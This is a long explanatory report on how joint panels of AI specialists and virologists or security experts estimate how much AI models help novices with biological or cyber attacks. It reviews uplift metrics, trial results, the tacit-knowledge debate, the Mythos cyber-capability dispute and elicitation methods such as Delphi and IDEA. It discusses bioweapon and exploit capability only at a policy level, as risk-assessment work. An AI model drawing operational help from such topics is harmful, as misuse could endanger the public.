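# Joint expert panels when AI specialists and domain scientists disagree about capability uplift

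## What capability uplift is and what a joint panel is asked to estimate

Capability uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. The term comes up mostly in discussions of misuse, such as the worry that an AI model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The large AI companies have published safety frameworks that call for extra safeguards when a model can give this kind of help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares their wordings for biological risk. OpenAI refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" for novices, Anthropic to models that "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and Google DeepMind to uplift for "low to medium resourced actors". None of these phrases contains a number, so somebody has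 to judge when a model meets the description.

A joint panel tries to get a usable estimate of uplift from two groups that often give very different answers. AI specialists build, test or forecast AI systems, while domain scientists work in the field where someone would use the AI, such as virology or computer security. The organisers usually rely on structured elicitation, a fixed procedure for obtaining numerical judgments and their uncertainty from experts. But no procedure helps much unless everyone on the panel is estimating the same quantity, which is hard to ensure with uplift.

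### A comparison between two conditions

An uplift figure needs two measurements, one with the AI and one without. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that one group of people attempt a task with web search and other ordinary resources while a second group attempts it with AI help. It also recommends a third run in which the AI does the task alone, because a good result in the second group could simply mean that people copied the model's answer.

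The condition without AI is hard to define and enforce. Researchers usually let participants in this group use the internet, but search engines now show AI-generated answers, and participants can use a chatbot at home. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, lists both problems. OpenAI's threshold is defined relative to the tools of 2021. A model could show a large uplift over the internet of 2021 and a much smaller one over today's, so two panellists with different years in mind would disagree about uplift even if they held the same view of the model.

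The choice of AI system matters just as much. The US National Academies looked at specialised biological design tools and concluded that they could not yet produce a pandemic-level pathogen autonomously. RAND, a US research organisation, looked mainly at general-purpose language models and warned that they were fast approaching expert-level performance in biology. Both conclusions can be right, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) uses them to argue for mapping each area of risk separately.

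Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND researchers use it for any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) has reserved it for help to bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next, which involves no human comparison. To address this, the guidelines offer a template sentence for uplift claims that specifies the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the outcome, the size of the change, the comparison, and the time period.

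In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) specified who counted as a "non-expert" before running a large study at Amazon of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attack planning. For the biology part, a non-expert had to have passed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science but not have finished a biology degree. This detail matters because a virologist who pictures a complete beginner and an AI specialist who pictures a bright second-year student will give different estimates for a reason unrelated to AI.

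### Percentage points or ratios

Two common ways to compare the measurements are by ratio and by difference. Suppose 1% of novices complete a hard task without AI and 5% complete it with AI, while on an easier task the figures are 40% and 60%. The AI helped more on the hard task by ratio (5 versus 1.5), but far more on the easier task by difference (20 percentage points versus 4).

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices took several computer-based biology tests with or without access to language models. Two of the tests change order when ranked by different measures of uplift.

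| Task | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task (invented) | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 5.0 |
| Easier task (invented) | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |

The better measure depends on how the result will be used. The difference directly gives the number of successes AI adds. If a thousand people attempt each of the invented tasks, that is 40 on the hard one and 200 on the easier one. The ratio suits someone who already has an estimate of the risk without AI and wants to know what to multiply it by, but it is unstable when the success rate without AI is near zero. In a trial with 100 people per group, one extra success in the group without AI would cut the hard task's ratio from 5.0 to 2.5, while the difference would fall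 only from 4 points to 3. With no successes in that group, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. That is reasonable if the true baseline is zero, but a small trial can record no successes by chance even when the true baseline is higher.

A third measure is the odds ratio, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When AI helps, the odds ratio is higher than the ratio of percentages. The novice study's headline is that AI access made people 4.16 times more accurate, but the uncertainty range given with that figure (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio. The study's adjusted accuracies, about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, give a ratio of percentages of roughly 3.5.

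### Four questions that panels run together

People who argue about uplift are often arguing about different things: what a model scores on a test, what a person achieves with it, how many people would try, and what harm follows. A standard risk formula keeps most of this apart. Anterola and colleagues write expected harm as

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

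and calculate it once with AI and once without; the gap is the harm that AI adds. Take an invented type of computer attack with 20 attempts a year and a 1% success rate, or one success every five years. If AI doubles the success rate, expected harm doubles. If AI also tempts ten more people to try, expected harm triples, although each attacker's own uplift is no bigger than before. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, go one step further and split attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes.

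The model's test score is evidence, sometimes very indirect, about the chance of success, but it is not part of that formula. AI specialists know most about the score itself, including how the test works, whether a model may have seen the questions in training, and how much better it would do with extra software tools. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, cite results from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions. The leading model in the original study scored 43.8%, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering within their own specialities. Anterola and colleagues put the best score by April 2026 at about 52%.

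Domain scientists have the advantage in judging what a person can achieve with the model, particularly if they have trained beginners and watched them fail. Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. AI specialists can add what they know about how people use these systems and how much practice changes the result. Gupta and colleagues found that written plans made with AI help sometimes earned ratings equal to expert instruction, but that a material improvement over public tools held up only for radiological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial in which 4 of 77 novices with AI finished the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without it. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests, computer tasks and laboratory work, so a panel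 would do well to say which kind of figure it means.

Neither machine-learning engineers nor virologists have much basis for estimating how many people would attempt an attack. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) states that a capability becomes a risk only through someone's intentions and actions. The people who study intentions are terrorism researchers, criminologists and intelligence analysts. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026), which describes a pilot workshop on AI and disease surveillance, assigns threat profiles and adversary incentives to a separate category of security and defence experts. Gupta and colleagues used a similar division when specialists graded the attack plans. A technical pool judged whether the science was right, while an operational pool judged whether security forces would stop the plot. Both pools then estimated the chance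 of mass casualties.

Estimating the harm from a successful attack requires other experts again. Epidemiologists and public-health planners can estimate it for an outbreak, and incident responders and insurers can for a computer attack. Anterola and colleagues want biological panels to include weapons experts who can judge whether a scenario is realistic and biodefence practitioners who know how well the barriers at each stage perform. A panel of only AI specialists and virologists is therefore well suited to the two questions about scores and human performance, but poorly suited to estimating the rest of the formula.

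### The 40% and the 4%

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A panel's organisers ask what share of novices would complete a hard laboratory task with AI help. An AI specialist says 40%, and a virologist says 4%.

The roles could easily be reversed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that real virologists, asked a question of this kind, gave a median answer of 40% for novices with AI and 30% for novices with only the internet. The invented experts' figures of 40% and 4% don't measure uplift until each expert also estimates how many novices would succeed without AI. If both think 2% would, the AI specialist is claiming 38 percentage points of uplift and the virologist 2. If the virologist thinks 4% would succeed anyway, the virologist is claiming no uplift.

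Each answer is a probability estimate, here the chance from 0% to 100% that a novice picked at random will finish the task. A single number doesn't show how sure the expert is, so organisers also ask for an uncertainty interval, a range the expert believes contains the true value. Murray and colleagues ask for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident the expert is that the truth lies between them. Suppose the AI specialist gives a range of 10% to 70% and the virologist gives 1% to 12%. Their best guesses differ tenfold, but both consider 11% possible. If their ranges were 35% to 45% and 3% to 5%, at least one of them would have to be badly wrong, because the ranges don't overlap.

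Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated person gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred events, about ten of them happen, and about nine in ten of that person's 90% intervals contain the right answer. Judging calibration takes many questions. A trial in which 4% of novices succeeded would show that the virologist's best guess was better on this occasion, but it would provide very little evidence about either expert's calibration.

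A conditional forecast is an estimate of one event on the assumption that another has happened. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% on the assumption that language models had reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A fivefold increase sounds more frightening than an increase of 1.2 percentage points, though both describe this change. Conditional forecasts are useful for joint panels because members can agree on what would follow from a capability while disagreeing about whether any model has it.

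Pooling means combining several people's estimates into one by a mathematical rule. If one expert estimates 40% and another estimates 4%, the plain average is 22%, which neither expert believes.

### Why ask a panel at all

Estimators would prefer stronger evidence than expert guesses. In computer security, they can at least start from breach reports and databases of known software flaws. For biology, Anterola and colleagues put the base rate of successful sophisticated attacks in the modern era at effectively zero. They acknowledge that a panel can refine estimates about such attacks, but that nobody can check those estimates against attacks that never happened. By contrast, a trial could settle the laboratory question in the example.

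Trials are slow, though. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a large study with human participants can take months, while models advance from week to week. At a June 2025 roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), a participant complained that the research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022. Other trials are impossible to run. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that no one can run a realistic study of the most capable state hackers attacking espionage targets. The remaining evidence is test scores, which are quick and inexpensive to obtain, and the judgment of people willing to say what the scores imply for the real world.

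Murray and colleagues looked for people who were experts in both AI and the field at risk. Such people are rare, and a single risk model could take up to a month of their part-time work. In the cybersecurity application, human experts estimated uplift for only one risk model, which covered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The team used language models to simulate the expert panel for the other risk models.

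Many published panels include only one side of the disagreement. Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The study behind the 0.3% and 1.5% figures recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Neither study had a separate group of AI specialists. Some meetings do include both sides. The Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 50 people from AI, biology and policy, and the organisers of the violet teaming workshop tried to put every kind of expert into each group of four or five. But the roundtable produced findings and policy options, and the workshop was meant to collect ideas about AI in disease surveillance rather than to measure risk.

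## Why AI specialists and domain scientists give different answers

The AI specialist who says 40% and the virologist who says 4% could both be interpreting good evidence honestly. People who expect high uplift usually start from AI test scores, which have risen fast, while those who expect little usually start from laboratory work, where people with all the right information still fail. A person's profession only loosely predicts their view. Some of the boldest claims of high uplift come from biologists and security researchers, and people at AI companies helped write one of the most sceptical reviews.

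### The case for high uplift in biology

In early 2023, AI systems scored below human experts on most published multiple-choice tests of biology relevant to misuse. They soon overtook the experts and approached perfect scores on most of these tests, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. The Virology Capabilities Test has remained difficult for longer, but the leading model in the original study still outscored 94% of the virologists. Scores kept rising in 2026. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the biosecurity group SecureBio found that this OpenAI model outscored every model the group had tested before on three of four knowledge tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the whole model family as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, and in cybersecurity.

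Developers have also tried to test tacit knowledge, since a virologist may object that such tests measure book knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes questions meant to be obscure to anyone who hasn't worked in the field or tried the procedure. Every model tested scored above 63%, the score of a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile, but below the experts' consensus score of 80%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that general-purpose models have some kinds of tacit knowledge and can now troubleshoot over video and audio.

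Brent, a molecular biologist, and McKelvey reject the premise that tacit knowledge is much of a barrier in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They argue that people can put into words what makes such projects succeed, so language models can pass it on. They also questioned three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate. That is good evidence about the quality of the instructions, but much weaker evidence that a beginner could follow them. The explosive is also an imperfect comparison, because chemicals don't mutate or die when mishandled.

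AI specialists can cite *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the source of the odds ratio of 4.16, as evidence about people as well as models. In the study, ten people from fields such as English and philosophy took written and multiple-choice tests over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet, so that each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, did longer coding and design tasks, typically one each, either with AI or without. Those with AI could consult several leading models from 2025 and check one against another. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

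Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight sets of tests. On one coding task, the average score was 78% with AI and 17% without. The researchers also had expert scores for four of the tests, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. They scored 41% against the experts' 31% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, but 25% against 33% on a molecular biology test. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models or colleagues. The comparison therefore shows how far AI can substitute for training, but not how far ahead an expert with AI would be.

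Models working alone often outscored novices who had their help. They scored 49% to the novices' 25% on the molecular biology test, and 61% to 42% on another set of biology questions. The researchers concluded that people weren't getting the best out of the models, and they found that novices who deferred more to the AI tended to do better. An AI specialist can reasonably infer that uplift will grow as people learn to use these systems, even if the systems stop improving. It is just as reasonable for a virologist to infer that the person limits the results, and will limit them more in a laboratory, where the model cannot simply do the task itself.

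Other results from the same study support the virologist's view. Participants who said they were 100% sure of an answer were right only about 45% of the time with AI and about 35% without it. AI failed to help on only one set of tasks, a virology design exercise for which both groups had received the key published paper. Novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers suspect that having the paper removed the need to search for information, which would suggest that a good part of AI's value lies in the search. But they had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some of the models refused to answer, so this result is weak evidence. Some participants also had experience testing and prompting language models, and may have used them better than a typical beginner would.

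### The case for low uplift in biology

The opposing case, the tacit-knowledge argument, predates language models. In 2014, three social scientists at King's College London held a workshop on whether synthetic biology, which aims to make living things easier to engineer, would put biological weapons within reach of amateurs. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) records two talks that set out the argument in detail.

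Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley drew on interviews with former members of the Soviet and American bioweapons programmes. The Soviet programme employed about 15,000 people and cost more than $20 billion over 60 years. The American one employed up to 4,500 people and cost about $700 million over 27 years. Both made some weapons from well-known agents, but the American weapons never met military requirements and the Soviet work on new pathogens never got beyond research and development. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributed much of this to organisation. Different teams handled research, production and testing, and where secrecy kept them apart, nobody noticed a problem until it was hard to fix. Civilian experience with a pathogen wasn't enough for weapons work, and the specific expertise it required could take more than a decade to develop.

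Kathleen Vogel studied a smaller case that is more relevant to the AI debate. In 2002, scientists published an experiment in which they made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and commentators worried that anyone could now order the DNA and follow the paper. Vogel interviewed the team, visited the laboratory, and found that the experiment depended on a cell preparation technique that was more than 20 years old but still took craft skill and was hard to transfer between laboratories. Twelve years after publication, the work was still difficult to repeat. Brent and McKelvey chose the same virus for their test of language models, so the disagreement is about whether anyone can describe the difficult steps well enough for a stranger to carry them out.

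Some synthetic biologists at the workshop agreed that Vogel's account fitted their own laboratories, but expected standard parts and near-foolproof protocols to remove the problem. Other participants replied that aircraft are built from standard parts too, but members of the public still can't build and fly one. Jefferson and colleagues noticed that each community had something to gain from its emphasis. Synthetic biologists wanted support for a powerful new field, some security experts exaggerated threats to attract resources, and social scientists stressed complexity because it justified their expertise. AI companies and the people who design tests for them have interests too, so a panel should ask its members to declare theirs.

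Robots may now be able to do some lab work that has depended on manual skill. Chan and colleagues describe a system in which AI agents direct a two-armed robot to grow and maintain cell cultures, with results comparable to manual work. This weakens the tacit-knowledge argument for anyone who can get access to such a machine. People without access are limited by a lack of equipment rather than a lack of skill.

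Early studies of language models seemed to support the sceptics. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed four of them. One reported potential uplift among a handful of students, but had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND's study of 45 participants and OpenAI's study of 100 included such a group and found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model, but didn't fully report whether it was statistically significant. The reviewers, who came largely from AI companies, universities and technology policy institutes, concluded that the evidence didn't support the popular concern.

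That conclusion is now out of date because it rests on models such as GPT-4, and a study of 45 or 100 people can easily miss a modest effect. The review's more durable point is that good information helps mainly at an early stage of an attack, after which the attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment that connected better information to success at the later stages. The laboratory trial has since filled part of that gap and supports the sceptics, since novices with AI did no better at finishing the core tasks.

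Test scores can also cover less than they appear to. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) places the new model Beam among the best on the Virology Capabilities Test, but the developers ran only the text questions and left out the 172 questions, out of 279, that need images. Someone whose experiment has gone wrong is often looking at something they can't interpret, so the missing questions may be the ones closest to laboratory work. The developers describe the test as measuring knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

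### Computer security and the Mythos dispute

In computer security, domain scientists are often the ones who expect high uplift. Bliss, England and Vigna (2026), in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, a short consultation for the US National Academies, expect AI to favour attackers in the near term. They argue that AI can reduce the steps needed to find a flaw, write code to exploit it or trick an employee. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and install fixes without breaking anything, which is slower even with AI. Bliss, a computer scientist specialising in cybersecurity, recalls in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026) that launching a sophisticated attack used to take a pretty sophisticated attacker.

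In cybersecurity, an AI agent can run its own code, see what happens and try again without any laboratory work, so a high test score is better evidence of what it could do in a real attack than it is in biology. Real networks still differ from test networks, and the National Academies consultation acknowledges that the field has no widely accepted way to measure how good AI is at attack or defence. The consultation expresses confidence about the direction of the change but says much less about its size. Its terms also ruled out formal findings and recommendations.

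Other security experts have more mixed views. In a survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive, 57% of experts said AI was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term. More than eight in ten also thought it very likely to improve every defensive task they were asked about, but many doubted that current systems could work without detailed human checking.

The sharpest recent argument in this field began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model was far better than earlier ones at both finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence for each skill separately.

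Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of exploiting flaws into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had said the two models were about equal, and they were partly right. The early internal version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Several of the tests were also so easy for both models that they couldn't show a difference.

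The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and more searching would have found more flaws even with an older model. Mythos Preview did poorly on curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, where it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools, though curl was a hard test because other AI tools had reportedly already checked the code. Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain was probably fewer false alarms and better identification of the flaws that mattered, both of which save human time.

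The same gap between tests and real targets appeared in government testing. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, but the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. A panel still debating that April model would also be assessing outdated software, because newer models have followed. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms another of its recent models on almost all its reported cyber tests, and that it matches or exceeds Mythos 5, which is modestly better than the Preview.

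### What a panel can resolve

Some of these disagreements are about words. Multiple-choice questions can test what OpenAI calls "tacit knowledge", but the cell preparation that Vogel described depends on practice. An AI specialist who says that models score well on tacit knowledge and a virologist who says that no model can teach it can both be right, because they mean different things by the term. The same problem arose at the 2014 workshop with "weapon", which could mean something that kills thousands or something that frightens people. Organisers can resolve most of this confusion by writing down the task and what counts as success before anyone gives a number.

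If the model already exists, organisers can settle assumptions about it fairly easily by naming the version, the tools it can use and whether its safeguards are on. That would have prevented much of the confusion over Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Assumptions about next year's model are harder to settle because nobody has seen it. A panel can still ask for a conditional forecast, such as how many novices would finish the task if a model matched the best human troubleshooters.

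Experts also picture different users. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university training in biology may gain more than a complete novice, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Specialists gain mostly speed and breadth. A lone attacker gets information but still has to do the work, while an organised group can share out the skills and equipment. A state programme is already capable, so it may gain relatively little, though even a small improvement could matter. A single estimate for "bad actors" would hide these differences, so a panel needs a separate estimate for each kind of user it cares about.

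Suppose the organisers go back to the two experts in the invented example and ask for an estimate in each of four cases.

| Novice and model | AI specialist | Virologist |
|---|---|---|
| Complete beginner, today's model | 10% | 4% |
| Complete beginner, next year's model | 20% | 6% |
| Biology student, today's model | 25% | 15% |
| Biology student, next year's model | 40% | 22% |

Judging by these figures, the AI specialist had been picturing a biology student using next year's model, while the virologist had been picturing a complete beginner using today's. Their original answers differed tenfold, but their answers within any one row differ by at most a little over threefold, so most of the apparent disagreement came from picturing different cases.

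The remaining disagreement in each row is mostly about facts, and a panel can resolve only some of it. Discussion can help when one side knows something the other doesn't. The AI specialist may know that a model's impressive score left out the image questions, and the virologist may know which step beginners usually get wrong. But discussion can't show whether good instructions can replace practice at the bench, how much better people will get at using AI, or whether an older model with the same budget would have found the flaws that Mythos Preview found. For questions like these, the panel may help most by designing an experiment. In the Mythos case, researchers could give both models the same code and the same spending limit. In biology, they could run a laboratory trial with beginners and biology students in separate groups.

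The two experts might also keep their original estimates. If the AI specialist still said 40% and the virologist still said 4% for the same student, model and task, their disagreement would be about facts, and the organisers would need a rule for what to do with the two numbers.

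## Discuss the estimates, then average them equally

An organiser who receives estimates of 40% and 4% needs some reason to think that AI specialists or virologists are better at estimating what novices can do before siding with either profession. Supporters of equal weighting, in which every expert's estimate counts the same, argue that nobody knows in advance which profession is better. They advise organisers to recruit a varied group, let the members question one another's reasons, collect a second private estimate from each person, and average the results.

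### Why count everyone the same

In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues call age, experience, publications and recommendations from colleagues very poor predictors of who will estimate well. A person's record on closely related questions is the best predictor, but organisers rarely have that record. The guide therefore requires only that panel members be able to understand the questions. It also advises organisers to look hard for people who differ in background and speciality, since they are more likely to approach a question in different ways.

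Equal weights also have practical advantages. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues point out in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that nobody has to defend equal weights, everyone understands them, and all the experts feel that they contribute. On a joint panel, either profession might reject a result that gave its members' estimates less weight. Hanea and colleagues favour unequal weights when organisers can base them on test scores, but advise against basing them on anything else, including experts' self-ratings.

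A simple mathematical argument also supports averaging. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) noted that the error of a group's mean can never exceed the average error of its members. If the true share of novices who finish the task is 10%, the mean of 40% and 4% is wrong by 12 percentage points. The AI specialist is wrong by 30 points and the virologist by 6, an average of 18. Picking one of the two experts at random would therefore be worse on average than using the mean, but an organiser who knew to pick the virologist would do better. In *Delphi* (1967), Dalkey also warned that a group has at least as much misinformation as any one of its members, which people tend to forget when they praise groups.

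### Delphi and the bombing estimate

In the Delphi procedure, experts give anonymous estimates in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed it at RAND in the early 1950s for a question whose answer nobody could test. They asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output to a quarter of its level at the time.

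The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, a hundredfold difference, and their last from 167 to 360, about a twofold difference. Mukherjee (2017), in *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?*, adds that this took five rounds about a week apart, and that the median rose from 200 to 276.

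Even convergence on that scale doesn't show that the final answers were closer to the truth. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) described the aim as the most reliable consensus of opinion. By 1967 Dalkey had come to expect a spread of final answers rather than unanimity. He also accepted that when nobody can check the answer, we can say only that opinions converge.

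RAND therefore ran experiments on questions with known answers, such as facts from an almanac. In 1968, students at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions, in 14 groups of 11 to 30 people. Anonymous feedback usually made the group's answer more accurate, while face-to-face discussion usually made it less accurate. But Dalkey described an earlier experiment that cast doubt on whether feedback caused such gains. In it, 23 people answered twenty questions and then revised their answers after seeing feedback. Another 11 people answered again without feedback, and their second answers were just as accurate, so much of the benefit may have come from thinking about the questions a second time.

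Other researchers disagreed about how well the method works. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, another RAND publication, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires. A later review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), was more favourable. Delphi did better than a plain statistical average of individual estimates in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons and worse in one, again with two ties. These counts don't measure the size of the gains, and the review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured procedures.

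Traditional Delphi also makes it hard for experts to clear up misunderstandings, because they never talk to one another. Hanea and colleagues conclude from earlier research that feedback needs to include people's reasons as well as their numbers. For example, a virologist on an uplift panel who learns only that the median estimate is 25% doesn't find out that most of the other panelists were picturing biology students.

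### The IDEA protocol, step by step

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate) is a version of Delphi with two rounds of estimates and an open discussion between them. It grew out of requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions.

Hemming and colleagues suggest recruiting 10 to 20 people, although panels gain little accuracy beyond 6 to 12. At least two specialists, preferably from outside the panel, check the draft questions for ambiguity. After an introductory meeting, each member researches the questions, using any source and talking to anyone except other members. The organisers share their own background material only after the first estimates are in, because people tend to stay close to any number they have just read. For an uplift panel, that material could include a model's test scores or the results of a laboratory trial.

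Each question about a quantity has four parts, the same four that Murray and colleagues use in their work on AI risk. For the laboratory task, the organisers might ask members to imagine 100 novices attempting it with a particular model, and then ask:

1. What is the lowest number that could plausibly finish?
2. What is the highest number that could plausibly finish?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

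The extremes come first so that people think about how things could turn out unusually badly or well before they settle on a best guess. For a question about a single event, such as whether a particular attack will happen this year, the organisers leave out the fourth part because the best guess is already a probability, and people find it confusing to say how confident they are in a probability.

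Members will have different levels of confidence in their ranges, so the organisers rescale every range to the same level, often 80%. Suppose the virologist answers 2, 10 and 4, with 60% confidence. The distance from the best guess to each end is multiplied by 80/60:

lower end = 4 − (4 − 2) × 80/60 = 1.3

upper end = 4 + (10 − 4) × 80/60 = 12

The virologist's range of 2 to 10 becomes 1.3 to 12, and the best guess stays at 4. This rough adjustment can produce impossible values, such as a negative number of novices, which the organisers set to zero. They don't ask everyone for an 80% range at the start because earlier research found that people were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level and the range was rescaled afterwards. Anyone who thinks the new range misrepresents their view can change it in the second round.

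The organisers then send everyone a chart of the estimates, labelled with codenames. A facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true figure higher or lower. This discussion is meant to share evidence and reveal whether people have read the question differently, without pushing them to agree. Members then make their second estimates privately, to limit pressure to conform. The organisers average the lowest, highest and best estimates separately, and publish the individual answers alongside the averages. Once the questions are ready, the process takes two to six weeks, so a panel could finish while the model it is assessing is still fairly recent.

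### Tests of the protocol

The main validation study, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), asked people to predict 14 measurements on and around Australia's Great Barrier Reef, including water temperature and the number of coral-eating starfish. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups. Eighteen dropped out after the first round, leaving 58 people in groups of five to nine. The researchers could later check the predictions for 13 of the 14 measurements.

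They scored accuracy on a scale where 0 is perfect and about 0.3 is the worst possible.

| Measure | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Typical individual's error | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Typical group average's error | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| Share of groups' 80% ranges containing the truth | 69% | 77% |

Most of the improvement came from averaging, which reduced the typical error from 0.042 to 0.032 before any discussion. A smaller improvement followed discussion. Individuals who changed their best guess moved closer to the truth about two-thirds of the time, but changes to a group's average improved it only about half the time. Pooling all 58 people's estimates worked no better than using those of a typical small group.

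The study also supports the claim that credentials are a poor guide to accuracy. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise was meaningfully related to accuracy in a person's own subject, and the most accurate participants weren't people their peers had recommended.

Some of the biggest corrections had little to do with scientific insight. One participant had entered 60 starfish per survey tow and changed it to 0.6 during the discussion. In an example from the practical guide, a group's average for the same quantity fell from 10.16 to 0.32 after three people revised their answers. The true figure was 0.14, so the revised average was much closer but still on the wrong side of 0.22, the level at which Australian scientists declare the start of an outbreak. A panel deciding whether a model "significantly helps" novices could likewise become far more accurate and still reach the wrong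 conclusion.

The protocol's developers also tested it in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency launched in 2011. Over four years, 150 people with widely varying expertise answered questions about world events in groups of about ten. The data cover 155 questions, though nobody answered more than 96. Hanea and colleagues report that most participants became more accurate after discussion. Those who commented more and read more of the shared material also tended to score better, though this may be because keen forecasters do more of both.

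Neither study had a control group that made a second estimate without discussion. This is a serious gap because Dalkey's control group improved as much as the group with feedback. The studies also didn't test what happens when two professions disagree. The reef participants were mostly ecologists, and the researchers mixed them at random, so the results are better evidence for averaging within a field than for averaging between AI specialists and virologists.

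### Two ways to pool 40% and 4%

Organisers can average equally weighted estimates in more than one way, and the results can differ. The simplest method is linear pooling, which takes the arithmetic mean of the percentages, here 22%.

Odds-based pooling takes the geometric mean of the odds instead. An estimate of 40% means odds of 40 to 60, or 2/3, and 4% means odds of 4 to 96, or 1/24. Their product is 1/36, and the square root of that is 1/6. Odds of 1/6 correspond to a probability of 1/7, or about 14%.

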